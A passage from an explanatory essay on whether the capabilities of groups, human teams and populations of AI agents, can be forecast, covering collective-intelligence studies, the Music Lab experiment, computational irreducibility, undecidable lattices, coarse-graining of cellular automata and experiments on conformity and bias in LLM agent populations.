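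The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. Bates and Gupta gave groups problems much like those in ordinary intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters. Woolley and colleagues chose tasks that covered different kinds of teamwork, including a shared typing task and a planned shopping trip. But task choice cannot explain the whole difference. According to Rowe and colleagues, the individual test in Woolley's first study was a set of matrix puzzles, in which a person picks the shape that completes a pattern. The groups also solved matrix puzzles, yet the correlation between individual and group scores on these puzzles was only 0.19.

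Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, questioned the factor itself. They reanalysed six published samples and found that it explained little of the variation in scores on many of the tasks. They also suggested two reasons the correlations between tasks could be inflated. Some groups may have done badly on every task because they did not try very hard. Able members can also raise a group's scores on many tasks without any separate property of the group. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data supported neither explanation, but agreed that the measures needed improvement.

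For a forecaster, the cause of the correlations matters less than whether they persist. A lazy group may well stay lazy, and its earlier scores would then help predict its later ones. They would help less if someone started paying the group for results. Rowe and colleagues therefore looked at how well c predicts performance on tasks that were not used to calculate it. Across 857 groups, the average correlation was 0.26. For members' average intelligence, it was only 0.06 in the 366 groups where researchers had measured it, although three older meta-analyses of group performance give a combined figure of 0.28.

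The results also seem to depend on who did the research. Rowe and colleagues found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Almost all the evidence that c predicts performance on later tasks comes from the same collaborators. About 80% of the samples were too small to reliably detect correlations of the expected size. Some of the independent studies had other problems, such as using only three tasks.

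*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the largest analysis, whose co-authors include Woolley and Malone, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of that factor was how people worked together, followed by individual skill and then the make-up of the group. *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021), a Carnegie Mellon University press release, described how people worked together as about twice as important as individual skill. Forecasters can't observe how a group works together until it has started working, so this result is more useful to those who can watch a trial run than to those who have only the members' test scores.

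The data seem to support a modest version of each side's view. Groups that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. But by Rowe and colleagues' calculation, the general factor accounts for only about 30% of the variation on a typical task, so other things account for most of it. They add that an ordinary individual intelligence test did no better on the same measure. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, have since reanalysed the 1,356 groups and now favour three narrower factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, beneath the general one.

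Members' abilities may matter even if their average intelligence correlates only weakly with the group's ability, because the average leaves out how members differ. Three people with IQs of 114, 115 and 116 have the same average as three with 100, 115 and 130, but may work together differently. In an experiment by Kosinski and others, which Rowe and colleagues describe, people took a multiple-choice matrix test alone and averaged an IQ of 122. The researchers then formed imaginary groups by taking the most common answer to each question. Groups of 12 scored 145, though their members had never met. Anyone could have calculated that result from the individual answers, but not by averaging the members' scores.

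### Measuring skill at the task itself

In *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the scores of 196 three-person groups. They first had 1,200 people work alone on puzzles that involved assigning students to rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and there were rules such as keeping two particular students apart. The team then put some of the same people into groups and gave them new puzzles of the same kind. They tested each statistical model on groups not used to fit it.

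A simple model used the members' average skill, how much their skill varied, their scores on the eyes test and whether they approached the puzzles in the same way. It predicted 24% of the variation between groups. The team then had a computer search through 100 models using 19 measures. These models predicted 36% on average and the best predicted 45%, though that top figure is probably slightly too high because it was picked from 100 results. Average skill was by far the most useful measure, nearly 12 times as important to the simple model's predictions as the eyes test.

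On a common scale, the estimates of how much members' measured abilities explain look like this:

| Analysis | What researchers measured in members | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Rowe and colleagues, 366 groups | Average intelligence | Under 1% |
| Woolley and colleagues, both studies | Average intelligence | 2% |
| Older meta-analyses | Average intelligence | 8% |
| Almaatouq and colleagues | Skill at the same task, plus other traits | 24–45% |
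| Bates and Gupta | Individual intelligence | About 80% |

The rows for Woolley and for Bates and Gupta are about a group's general score, and the other rows are about particular tasks. Only Almaatouq and colleagues checked their predictions on groups the model had not seen, which is the harder test.

Even their best model left 55% of the variation unexplained, and they suggest that group performance may have a fundamental "limit to prediction". That is possible, but a forecast might miss either because the forecaster didn't measure the right things about the members or because the same three people might have done better on another day. Each group attempted each puzzle once, so the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

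### One market, run eight times

To separate them, researchers have to run the same process more than once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

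In each of two experiments, the site randomly assigned about 1,400 people to choose songs without knowing what anyone else had done. It assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order, and the second showed them in a list with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

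Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, meaning its fraction of all downloads in a world. Its unpredictability was the average difference in market share between all possible pairs of worlds:

u = average of |mⱼ − mₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

Suppose a song gets 5% of downloads in one world and 2% in each of two others. The three differences are 3, 3 and 0 percentage points, so u is 2 points.

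This number sets a minimum error for any forecast made before the worlds start. A forecaster who knows the songs and the kind of people taking part has the same information about every world, so has to give the same forecast for all of them. The forecast's errors in any two worlds must add up to at least the difference between the song's results in those worlds. Averaged over all pairs, the forecaster's error therefore can't be less than u/2, however much they study the song. In the example, the minimum is 1 point, and a forecast of 2% achieves it.

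Some of the spread comes only from having different people in each world. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the people who had chosen independently into two halves, 1,000 times over, and compared the halves. The worlds where people could see each other's choices differed more than the halves did, and they differed even more when the list was sorted by popularity. In general, the best songs (as judged by the independent listeners) never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

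Salganik and colleagues concluded that outcomes have inherent limits on predictability "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". That is too strong if "information" includes what happens after the start. Someone who watched the first few hundred downloads in one world would learn something specific to that world, and might do much better than the floor.

They also pointed out that anyone who saw only one world would find plenty of agreement about which songs were good, and would think in retrospect that success had been predictable.

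Music Lab measured outcomes rather than abilities. It recorded which song came top in each market, which is an outcome like the order in which Werfel's robots lay their bricks, but it defined no task at which a market could succeed or fail. One such task could be to put one of the ten best songs in the market's own top ten. The success rate might be fairly stable across worlds even though the winning song changes.

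### From people to AI agents

The method of repeated runs works almost unchanged for AI agents. A developer can give the same group the same task 20 times and record how much the results vary. If forecast errors are much larger than this variation would cause, the forecasters are missing something they could in principle learn. If the errors are about as large as the variation would cause, studying the agents more closely beforehand will not help. The usual target of a capability forecast is the success rate. If a group finishes a job in nine runs out of ten, its ability is well understood even if nobody can predict which run will fail.

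The human studies also suggest measuring members' skill at the task itself. In Almaatouq's experiment, this skill predicted group performance much better than a test of social perceptiveness did. General intelligence tests have a mixed record. Riedl's results suggest that short trials of the whole group would add information that tests of individual members don't provide.

Agents are easier to study than people in some respects. People remember a puzzle they have already solved, so researchers cannot rerun a human group from the same starting point, and Music Lab needed new visitors for every world. A developer can restart identical copies of an agent with no memory of the previous run and sample one agent's responses to a situation as often as needed.

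Copying also makes the human correlations harder to apply, because they depend on some groups having more able members than others. If every group consists of copies of one model, the members' average ability is the same in every group and cannot explain why one group does better than another. Any differences must come from how the groups organise their work, or from chance. The correlations also only help to rank groups. They don't predict how much better a group will do than one member alone, or how many members a job needs, and the groups in Rowe and colleagues' review had at most six people.

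## What theory says about the limits of prediction

The studies of human groups leave open how well someone could forecast a group if they knew everything about its members. Ideas from computer science, physics and philosophy suggest that even complete knowledge might not be enough. Together they make an argument for the strong claim:

1. A collective is a computation with no shortcut, so finding its result takes about as much work as the collective itself does.
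2. A capability is a fact about that result.
3. People cannot do the computation themselves.

Conclusion: people cannot know beforehand what a collective will be able to do.

This avoids the mistake in the termite argument because it is about outside observers, including those who know every agent's instructions and can read every message.

### Computations without a shortcut

The usual illustration of the first premise is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together at each step by one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

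Rule 30 is the most famous:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single black cell, anyone can work out the first few rows by hand:

```
step 0          1
step 1        1 1 1
step 2      1 1 0 0 1
step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell turns white (0) at step 2. In the row above, that cell and both its neighbours are 1, so centre OR right gives 1, and left XOR that result gives 0.

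The middle column so far reads 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about it: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white appear equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of computation. A billion steps had produced no repetition. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates to reach the nth cell, and Wolfram had looked for a much faster way for more than 35 years.

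Rule 150 is almost the same (left XOR centre XOR right) but has a shortcut. The cell next to the middle on line n is black if 2 divides n an odd number of times and white otherwise. Two divides a million six times, so the cell on the millionth line is white, and nobody has to compute the 999,999 lines before it.

Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many computational steps as the system itself takes. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) gives a general reason to expect such systems. Some automata are universal, meaning that with the right starting row they can carry out any calculation a computer can. A method that always predicted a universal automaton in far fewer steps would have to run on some computer, and the automaton could imitate that computer. The method would then have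 to predict its own computation in fewer steps than that computation takes, which is impossible.

This reasoning rules out a shortcut that works for every starting row, but a particular starting row may still have one. Mathematicians have proved that rule 110 is universal, but Wolfram only "strongly" suspects that rule 30 is irreducible. A complicated appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility. In one four-colour automaton that Wolfram found, the middle column looked random for about 250 steps and then stayed the same colour for at least the next million.

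Weak emergence, which Bedau defined in 1997, is closely related to computational irreducibility. A property is weakly emergent if it can be derived, but only by simulation. If rule 30 is irreducible, the colour of its billionth middle cell is weakly emergent. A group's abilities can be weakly emergent without being unknowable, because simulation can still derive them.

AI agents meet the condition for Wolfram's general argument because an agent with a code runner can execute any program that fits in its computer's memory. No shortcut can therefore predict everything such agents might do. This makes the first premise plausible for the exact record of a run, with every message in order, but it is false for the results of some collectives. The proof that Werfel's robots will finish their building is a shortcut, since it holds for any number of robots and requires no simulation.

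### Undecidable magnets

A problem is undecidable if no method can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) proved in *More Really is Different* that some large-scale properties of a simple physical model are undecidable. They did this to strengthen Anderson's argument that knowing the fundamental laws isn't enough.

Their model is the Ising lattice, a grid of tiny magnets called spins. Each spin is in state 0 or 1 and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. The energy of the whole grid is

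H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x

where s_x is the state of the spin at position x, c_xy is the strength of the interaction between neighbours x and y, and M_x is an outside magnetic field at x. In a periodic lattice, the same block of interactions repeats for ever. The ground state is an arrangement of spins with the lowest possible energy.

Gu and colleagues designed blocks of spins that compute. If the field fixes the spins along one edge of a block, the lowest-energy arrangement of the rest puts the answer to a logical operation on the opposite edge. They tiled the plane with these blocks so that each layer of the lattice represents one step of a cellular automaton, with the starting row fixed by a field along the first edge. The ground state then contains the automaton's whole infinite history. They also added "magnifier" blocks that settle into all 1s or all 0s according to the signal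 passing through them. The share of spins in state 1 (the magnetisation) then depends almost entirely on the share of the automaton's cells that are alive over all time. The share of live cells can depend on the output of any computation the automaton carries out, and no general method can calculate it.

The theorem therefore implies that no single method can compute the ground-state magnetisation of every infinite periodic lattice of this kind from its interactions. The same is true of three other properties: the strength of the correlation between spins a fixed distance apart, the distance over which spins are correlated, and the number of ground states. For each property, there is also at least one lattice for which nobody can prove the value.

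This is a stronger result than Wolfram's in one way, because magnetisation is an average. Looking only at averages does not guarantee an answer.

But the result depends on the lattice being infinite. Gu and colleagues accept that physicists can solve many periodic lattices, and that most scientists would call the behaviour of any finite system computable. They reply that physicists need infinite models to understand real materials, for example to explain why water boils at a definite temperature. This is a good reply about physics, but it gives little support to the argument about AI groups, whose runs end when the tokens, money or time run out.

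Some finite problems are still impractical to solve. Wolfram notes that simulating an automaton with N cells and k colours for at most kᴺ steps always reveals its fate, because by then it must have repeated an earlier state. With only 300 black-and-white cells, that limit is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰ steps, and he presumes that no general method is dramatically faster.

A forecast about a group of agents usually comes with a much lower limit on how long they run. For example, running Anthropic's 45 flaw-hunting agents for at most 27 million tokens would show whether they find 200 flaws within that limit. That may be expensive, but the question is decidable and the run isn't astronomically long.

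### Coarse answers about complicated systems

The second premise is true, but it isn't enough to establish the argument's conclusion. A person can know one fact about a result without knowing the rest. Many different exchanges of messages could have led the flaw-hunting agents to 266 flaws, and someone forecasting the total doesn't need to know which exchange will happen.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested whether irreducible systems allow such partial predictions. They divided an automaton's row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, which throws information away. Then they looked for a new rule that could run directly on the coarse cells and never go wrong:

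P(f^(N×t)(a)) = g^t(P(a))

Here, a is any starting row, f is one step of the original rule, g is one step of the coarse rule, and P replaces blocks with coarse cells. Running the original rule for N × t steps and then applying P must give exactly the same row as applying P to the starting row and then running the coarse rule for t steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. They did not know whether these rules have no coarse version or whether their computers were too slow to find one.

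The number 240 is easy to misread. A coarse version can be as hard to predict as the original, and some coarse versions contain hardly any information. Two years later, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, added further examples, and the usefulness of the predictions varies a lot:

| Original automaton | Coarse version | What the coarse version predicts |
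|---|---|---|
| Rule 146, which looks random | Rule 128, using blocks of three | How long each solid black region lasts |
| Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic | A three-colour rule, using blocks of two | Where there are jams, moving cars and empty road |
| Albert and Culik's 14-colour universal automaton | A four-colour rule under which nothing changes, using blocks of two | Where three kinds of lasting structure are |
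| Rule 110, which is universal | Rule 0, using blocks of five | That one five-cell pattern never comes back |
| Rule 30 | None found | Nothing |

Rule 146 is the most encouraging case. A coarse cell is black only if all three cells in its block are black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black too, so every black region loses one block from each end every three steps of rule 146. A region five blocks wide is therefore three blocks wide after three steps, one block wide after six, and gone after nine. This forecast is exact even when the surrounding cells look like noise. However, nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

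Rule 110 has been proved universal, but the forecast from its coarse description is nearly worthless. The coarse rule correctly predicts that the pattern 01010, which can appear in the starting row, will never appear afterwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves called this "trivial". *Prediction* (2010), a later review, described rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable", which greatly overstates the result. Albert and Culik's automaton is a better example of a universal system with a useful coarse description. However, Albert and Culik had left part of its rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld got their result by filling the blanks with an instruction to stay the same colour.

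They also argued that almost every automaton has some coarse version if the blocks are large enough. The rule for large blocks is a huge table, but a short program can generate it from the original rule, so the table must contain many regularities. They tested thousands of random rules and found that coarse versions existed more often when the table was more regular. They could not prove the connection, and many of the coarse versions they counted were of the trivial kind.

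Their test is also stricter than most forecasts need to be, because the coarse rule must never make a mistake. Rule 30 failed it, yet a rough forecast about rule 30 is easy. In Wolfram's count, 481 of the first 1,000 cells in the middle column were black. Someone who assumed that share would continue would have predicted 48.1% for the first billion cells, about two percentage points below the true figure of 50.0025%. They could have made this forecast without knowing any shortcut for individual cells.

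Asking a coarse question does not always make things easier, as the magnets show. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, describe a more concrete example called Antihydra. It is a Turing machine, a model computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and the question is whether it ever stops. After its first 11 steps, two numbers describe everything on the tape, and they start at (0, 4). The machine then follows these rules:

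- If the second number is even, add 2 to the first number. Multiply the second by 1.5 and add 2.
- If the second number is odd and the first is above 0, subtract 1 from the first number. Multiply the second by 1.5 and add 1.5.
- If the second number is odd and the first is 0, stop.

The pair goes from (0, 4) to (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). Those four moves replace 908 steps of the machine, and later moves replace far more. In October 2026, still nobody knew whether Antihydra ever stops. Dos Santos and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that found and proved similar rules for eleven machines that had no documented analysis, and nobody knows whether those stop either. A system can therefore have excellent shortcuts for its details while a yes-or-no question about its fate remains open. (Here too the difficulty comes from allowing unlimited time. Whether Antihydra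 stops within its first million steps is easy to check.)

Capabilities are coarse properties. A success rate on a named task ignores the order of messages, the wording of plans and which agent had the decisive idea. A collective can therefore be irreducible in every detail and still have a predictable success rate, so the formal argument fails as it stands. But Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that each system allows only certain coarse descriptions, so an observer can't expect every convenient summary to work. Forecasters have to find out by experiment which summaries work for AI agents, and mean-field methods have already predicted the behavior of some populations of agents well.

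### Running a copy

The third premise is true only of people who make predictions by hand. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps for a prediction, but it doesn't restrict who or what carries them out, so a computer can do it. A developer can copy a group of agents, along with their instructions and files, run the copy on Monday, and use the result to forecast what the original will do on Tuesday.

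Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a single copy's result is weak evidence of how often the group succeeds. If 18 of 20 copies finish a job, the true success rate is probably between about 70% and 97%.

Forecasters sometimes cannot copy the system they want to predict because it does not exist yet. To predict what groups of next year's agents will be able to do, they have only this year's agents to run. In other cases, the agents exist but forecasters cannot duplicate their surroundings. Wolfram points out that a complete prediction requires a system's full starting conditions as well as its rules, a lesson he credits to chaos theory. Developers can save an agent's files and restore them later, but they cannot do this with the customers it emails or the rival firms it trades against. They can build a simulated market, but the forecast is then only as accurate as the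 simulation.

For a job that someone needs to do only once, a successful trial leaves nothing to forecast. If a copy proves the theorem, the developers have their proof. What they wanted was a cheaper way of finding out whether the attempt was worth paying for, and irreducibility, where it holds, does rule out an exact cheap simulation. (The cost of trial runs is a large part of why the strong claim is hard to test.)

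The developer also learns about only one arrangement of the group from a trial. Wolfram made a similar point about automata in a 1985 paper. Following one starting row is straightforward, but finding out whether any starting row leads to a given pattern can require checking nearly all 2ⁿ black-and-white rows of length n. A developer designing a group of agents has many choices to make, such as whether to have a leader or whether agents can edit each other's files. Thirty yes-or-no choices give more than a billion possible groups.

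A success is therefore more informative than a failure, because it shows that a group can do the job, while a failure shows only that one arrangement failed once, as happened in the attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem before agents had a shared record of their work. Forecasting what a group can do "under stated conditions" doesn't require a search through possible arrangements, as long as the conditions really specify the arrangement. The search is still needed to forecast what a model's agents could do under the best arrangement anyone might invent, and this is the part of the formal argument that holds up best.

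### Predicting someone cleverer

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the argument about Deep Blue's moves into a proof that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

Yampolskiy's proof works best for a person who has to predict every move unaided. It doesn't rule out predicting some of the decisions, and a person with a copy of the system could predict many without being clever, just as anyone with a copy of a chess program can run it to find its next move. The proof doesn't include Arbital's exception for predictions made with a machine's help.

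More importantly for capability, the conclusion covers only specific actions. Yampolskiy himself says that statistical predictions can still beat chance, and that the developers of AlphaZero, a later game-playing program from DeepMind, could predict just as well as Deep Blue's developers that their system would try to win.

In 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, described Vingean uncertainty as a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Yampolskiy's proof concerns behaviour, while Vingean uncertainty also bears on capability. It suggests that the capabilities of a very capable system may be easier to forecast than those of a mediocre one. For example, a forecaster would struggle to predict the winner of a chess game between two average players, but could much more easily predict the result if the world champion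 played a beginner.

Chess ratings turn this into arithmetic. In the standard Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. The formula contains no chess positions and no moves. It does need ratings, which come from earlier games, so it works for a new program only after the program has played. Likewise, a forecaster cannot know that a group of agents is the "stronger player" at some task without evidence of its strength.

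Chess is also an unusually easy case because everyone knows the rules and what counts as winning. Yampolskiy discusses a harder case, which Arbital calls strong cognitive uncontainability. A system is strongly uncontainable if it can win using options that people did not imagine and would not have recognised as good even if they had seen them. In a field such as human psychology, where much is unknown, a forecaster may call a task impossible because every method they can think of fails, and the system might then succeed with another. This supports the narrower version of the strong claim, about abilities that nobody had listed, and it suggests that forecasters will underestimate very capable systems more often than they overestimate them.

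In well-understood fields, people can still set firm upper limits on what an agent can do. According to Arbital, for example, even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. A forecaster who knows the chemistry can rule this out without knowing anything about the agent or how many copies of it there are.

### One program or a thousand

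Writers often cite Rice's theorem to support claims of unpredictability. The theorem rules out a general method for answering any non-trivial question about what programs compute, meaning any question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Gu and colleagues give the example of whether a program squares its input.

No checker can always tell whether a program squares its input. To prove this, suppose such a checker existed. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M to the end, ignores its result, and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input if M stops, and produces nothing if M runs forever. Using the checker on the new program would therefore tell us whether M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

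The theorem rules out a single method that works for every algorithm, but as Gu and colleagues say, people may well be able to settle the question for a specific machine. Werfel and colleagues did so for their robots' rules, and programmers regularly prove that particular pieces of software do what they should. People sometimes take the theorem to mean more than this, as Rahwan and Cebrian did when they wrote, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, that Turing and Alonzo Church had shown that nobody can make sure an algorithm has certain properties without running it.

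The theorem also doesn't cover questions with a time limit. Whether a program squares 12 within a million steps is decidable, because someone can run it for that long and check the result. Most statements about capability include such a limit, since they specify a task and an amount of computation.

Even where Rice's theorem does apply, it gives no reason to think that a group is less predictable than a single agent. The theorem is about single programs, and a group is formally a single program too, because one computer can run a thousand agents by giving each a turn and storing their messages in memory. A single agent with a code runner already falls under the theorem, as does ordinary software that contains no AI. Irreducibility is not specific to groups either. Antihydra is a single machine with six internal states, and no one who has tried has found out whether it stops.

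Groups may be harder to predict for more practical reasons. If each of ten agents can be in any of 1,000 situations, the group can be in 10³⁰ combinations of them, far too many to check one by one. Small differences in timing can also change which agent edits a file first.

But a larger number of parts can make coarse predictions easier. According to *Prediction*, an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet a thermometer and some school physics are enough to predict the air's pressure if the room warms by ten degrees. Nobody could do that for three molecules, because averages become steady only when there are very many molecules and no small group dominates. Adding more AI agents to a group won't necessarily make its average steadier, because one lead agent can change what all the others do, and copies of the same model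 can all make the same mistake.

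## Experiments that predict a population from one agent

Researchers have tested whether the behavior of AI agents averages out across a population, as the motion of air molecules does. They put one agent in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it makes each choice. If the counts describe the agent well enough, a forecaster should be able to predict what a thousand copies will do together.

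The agents in these experiments are much simpler than the ones that search for security flaws. Each is a language model without tools that repeatedly picks one of a few options.

### A bias that appears only after some history

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, a standard laboratory model of how conventions form. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and its prompt did not mention a wider group.

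The groups nevertheless agreed on a single letter. With three of the four language models tested, they did so within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 took about as long. A simple mathematical model of the game that long predates language models reproduced how agreement grew.

That model gives every letter the same chance of winning, but groups of agents favoured some letters over others. When the list was the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, and a single agent with no memory also overwhelmingly chose A. The result was harder to explain when the list had only two letters, Q and M. Groups of agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 70B tended to settle on M, although a single agent with an empty memory picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is compatible with having no preference.

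Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to the agents' third encounter. An agent nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, which produced an even split at the second encounter. At the third, an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56.3%. Agents then succeeded with M more often, which made them even more likely to use it.

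According to the study, the group's bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". This is true of agents tested with an empty memory, and it is good support for the weak claim that such tests are not enough to predict the bias. But the measurements that explain the bias also come from single agents, tested after being given a short history. Someone who had run those tests first could have predicted which letter would win.

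General theories were less accurate in predicting how easily a minority can overturn a convention. They had suggested that a stubborn 10% to 40% of a group could impose its own letter on the rest. In the experiments, the share needed ranged from 2% with one model to 67% with another, and also depended on which letter the group was already using.

### One number for following the majority

In the naming game, an agent learns about the group one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; later version in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead showed each agent everyone's choices at once. The group starts evenly split between two meaningless options, labelled k and z. The program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and the option each supports, and asks which it wants to support. The agent has no memory and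 gets no reward for agreeing.

Write m for the group's average opinion, meaning the number of agents who support the first option minus the number who support the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 in an evenly split group and 1 or −1 in a unanimous one. For nine of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent chose the first option approximately followed the same S-shaped curve:

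P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Only β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, differs between models. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, and an agent with a very large β always joins the majority. The same formula describes how tiny magnets line up in a simple model of a ferromagnet.

Mean-field theory then predicts the group. An agent chooses the first option with probability P and the second with probability 1 − P, so its opinion averages P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(βm). The group's average therefore stops moving when

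m = tanh(βm)

Suppose β is 1.5 and the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. The next agents to choose will average tanh(0.3), or about 0.29, which increases the majority. Once m reaches 0.29, they average 0.41, and at 0.41 they average 0.55. The majority stops growing when m = tanh(1.5m), which happens at about 0.86, with 93% of the group supporting one option. If β is 1 or less, the only solution to m = tanh(βm) is m = 0, so no lasting majority forms.

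Even in a unanimous group, an agent with a β of 1.5 has about a 5% chance of dissenting when its turn comes, so a group of 50 would typically have two or three dissenters. Unanimity becomes likely only when the expected number of dissenters falls to about one, which happens when β is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size (2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000). Below that β, the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with group size.

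For most models, β also fell as groups got larger. The size at which it drops below the necessary level is the largest group that can be expected to agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the necessary level at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In direct tests with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku reached it in none.

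The limits are estimates, and there is little evidence for the largest groups. For GPT-4 Turbo, the time to agreement among 1,000 agents comes from a single run. In AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo says that all the models followed the same law, but the 2024 version made an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. He also says in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

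The formula also depends on the options being meaningless. When De Marzo and colleagues labelled them "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes" and the curve no longer fitted. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, dealt with this by adding a second number, h, for the agents' own preference:

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

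They measured β and h for nine models on about 100 pairs of opinions. The theory predicts that a group that starts on the side its members don't prefer can stay stuck there if h is small enough. When β is 1.5, h must be below about 0.14. To test this, they chose 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The predicted boundary correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed stuck from the pairs where they switched to the preferred side. For example, groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B always switched to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, but could get stuck on the disfavoured side of a question about gender.

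### What changes with group size

The naming game is harder to predict than majority-following because an agent's choice depends on its history. But with two words, each encounter can go only four ways, since the agent and its partner can each say either word. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore have only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memory states.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extracted each model's probability of saying each word in each of these states and stored the probabilities in a table. Their simulated agents then used the table instead of running the language model, which made very large groups practical to simulate. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's announcement for City St George's, University of London.

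The table was a good substitute for the real agents. In a preprint of the article, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared its stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memory states of one model. They found a significant difference in four states, when chance alone would produce about three. In the three cases they checked, live groups also ended up with nearly the same biases as simulated ones.

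The team tested four models on eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some preferences, so that a group settled on the favoured word more often than a single agent chose it.
- It created preferences in groups whose members had none at the start.
- It reversed others, so that a group settled on the word its members had initially disfavoured.

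The outcome depended as much on the model as on the words. Single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 59.9% of groups of 3 settled on "African", as did 72.0% of groups of 10, 98.1% of groups of 100, and all groups of 1,000. In a group of three, the first few encounters can decide the result, much as early downloads did in Music Lab, so even a forecaster who knew everything about the agents would be wrong about two times in five. With 1,000 agents, the chance effects of early encounters average out.

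The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", while groups of Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White" remained uncertain up to about 10,000 agents. Quadir writes that group size matters "in ways that cannot be extrapolated". For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more, so extrapolating from groups of up to five would have predicted the wrong word.

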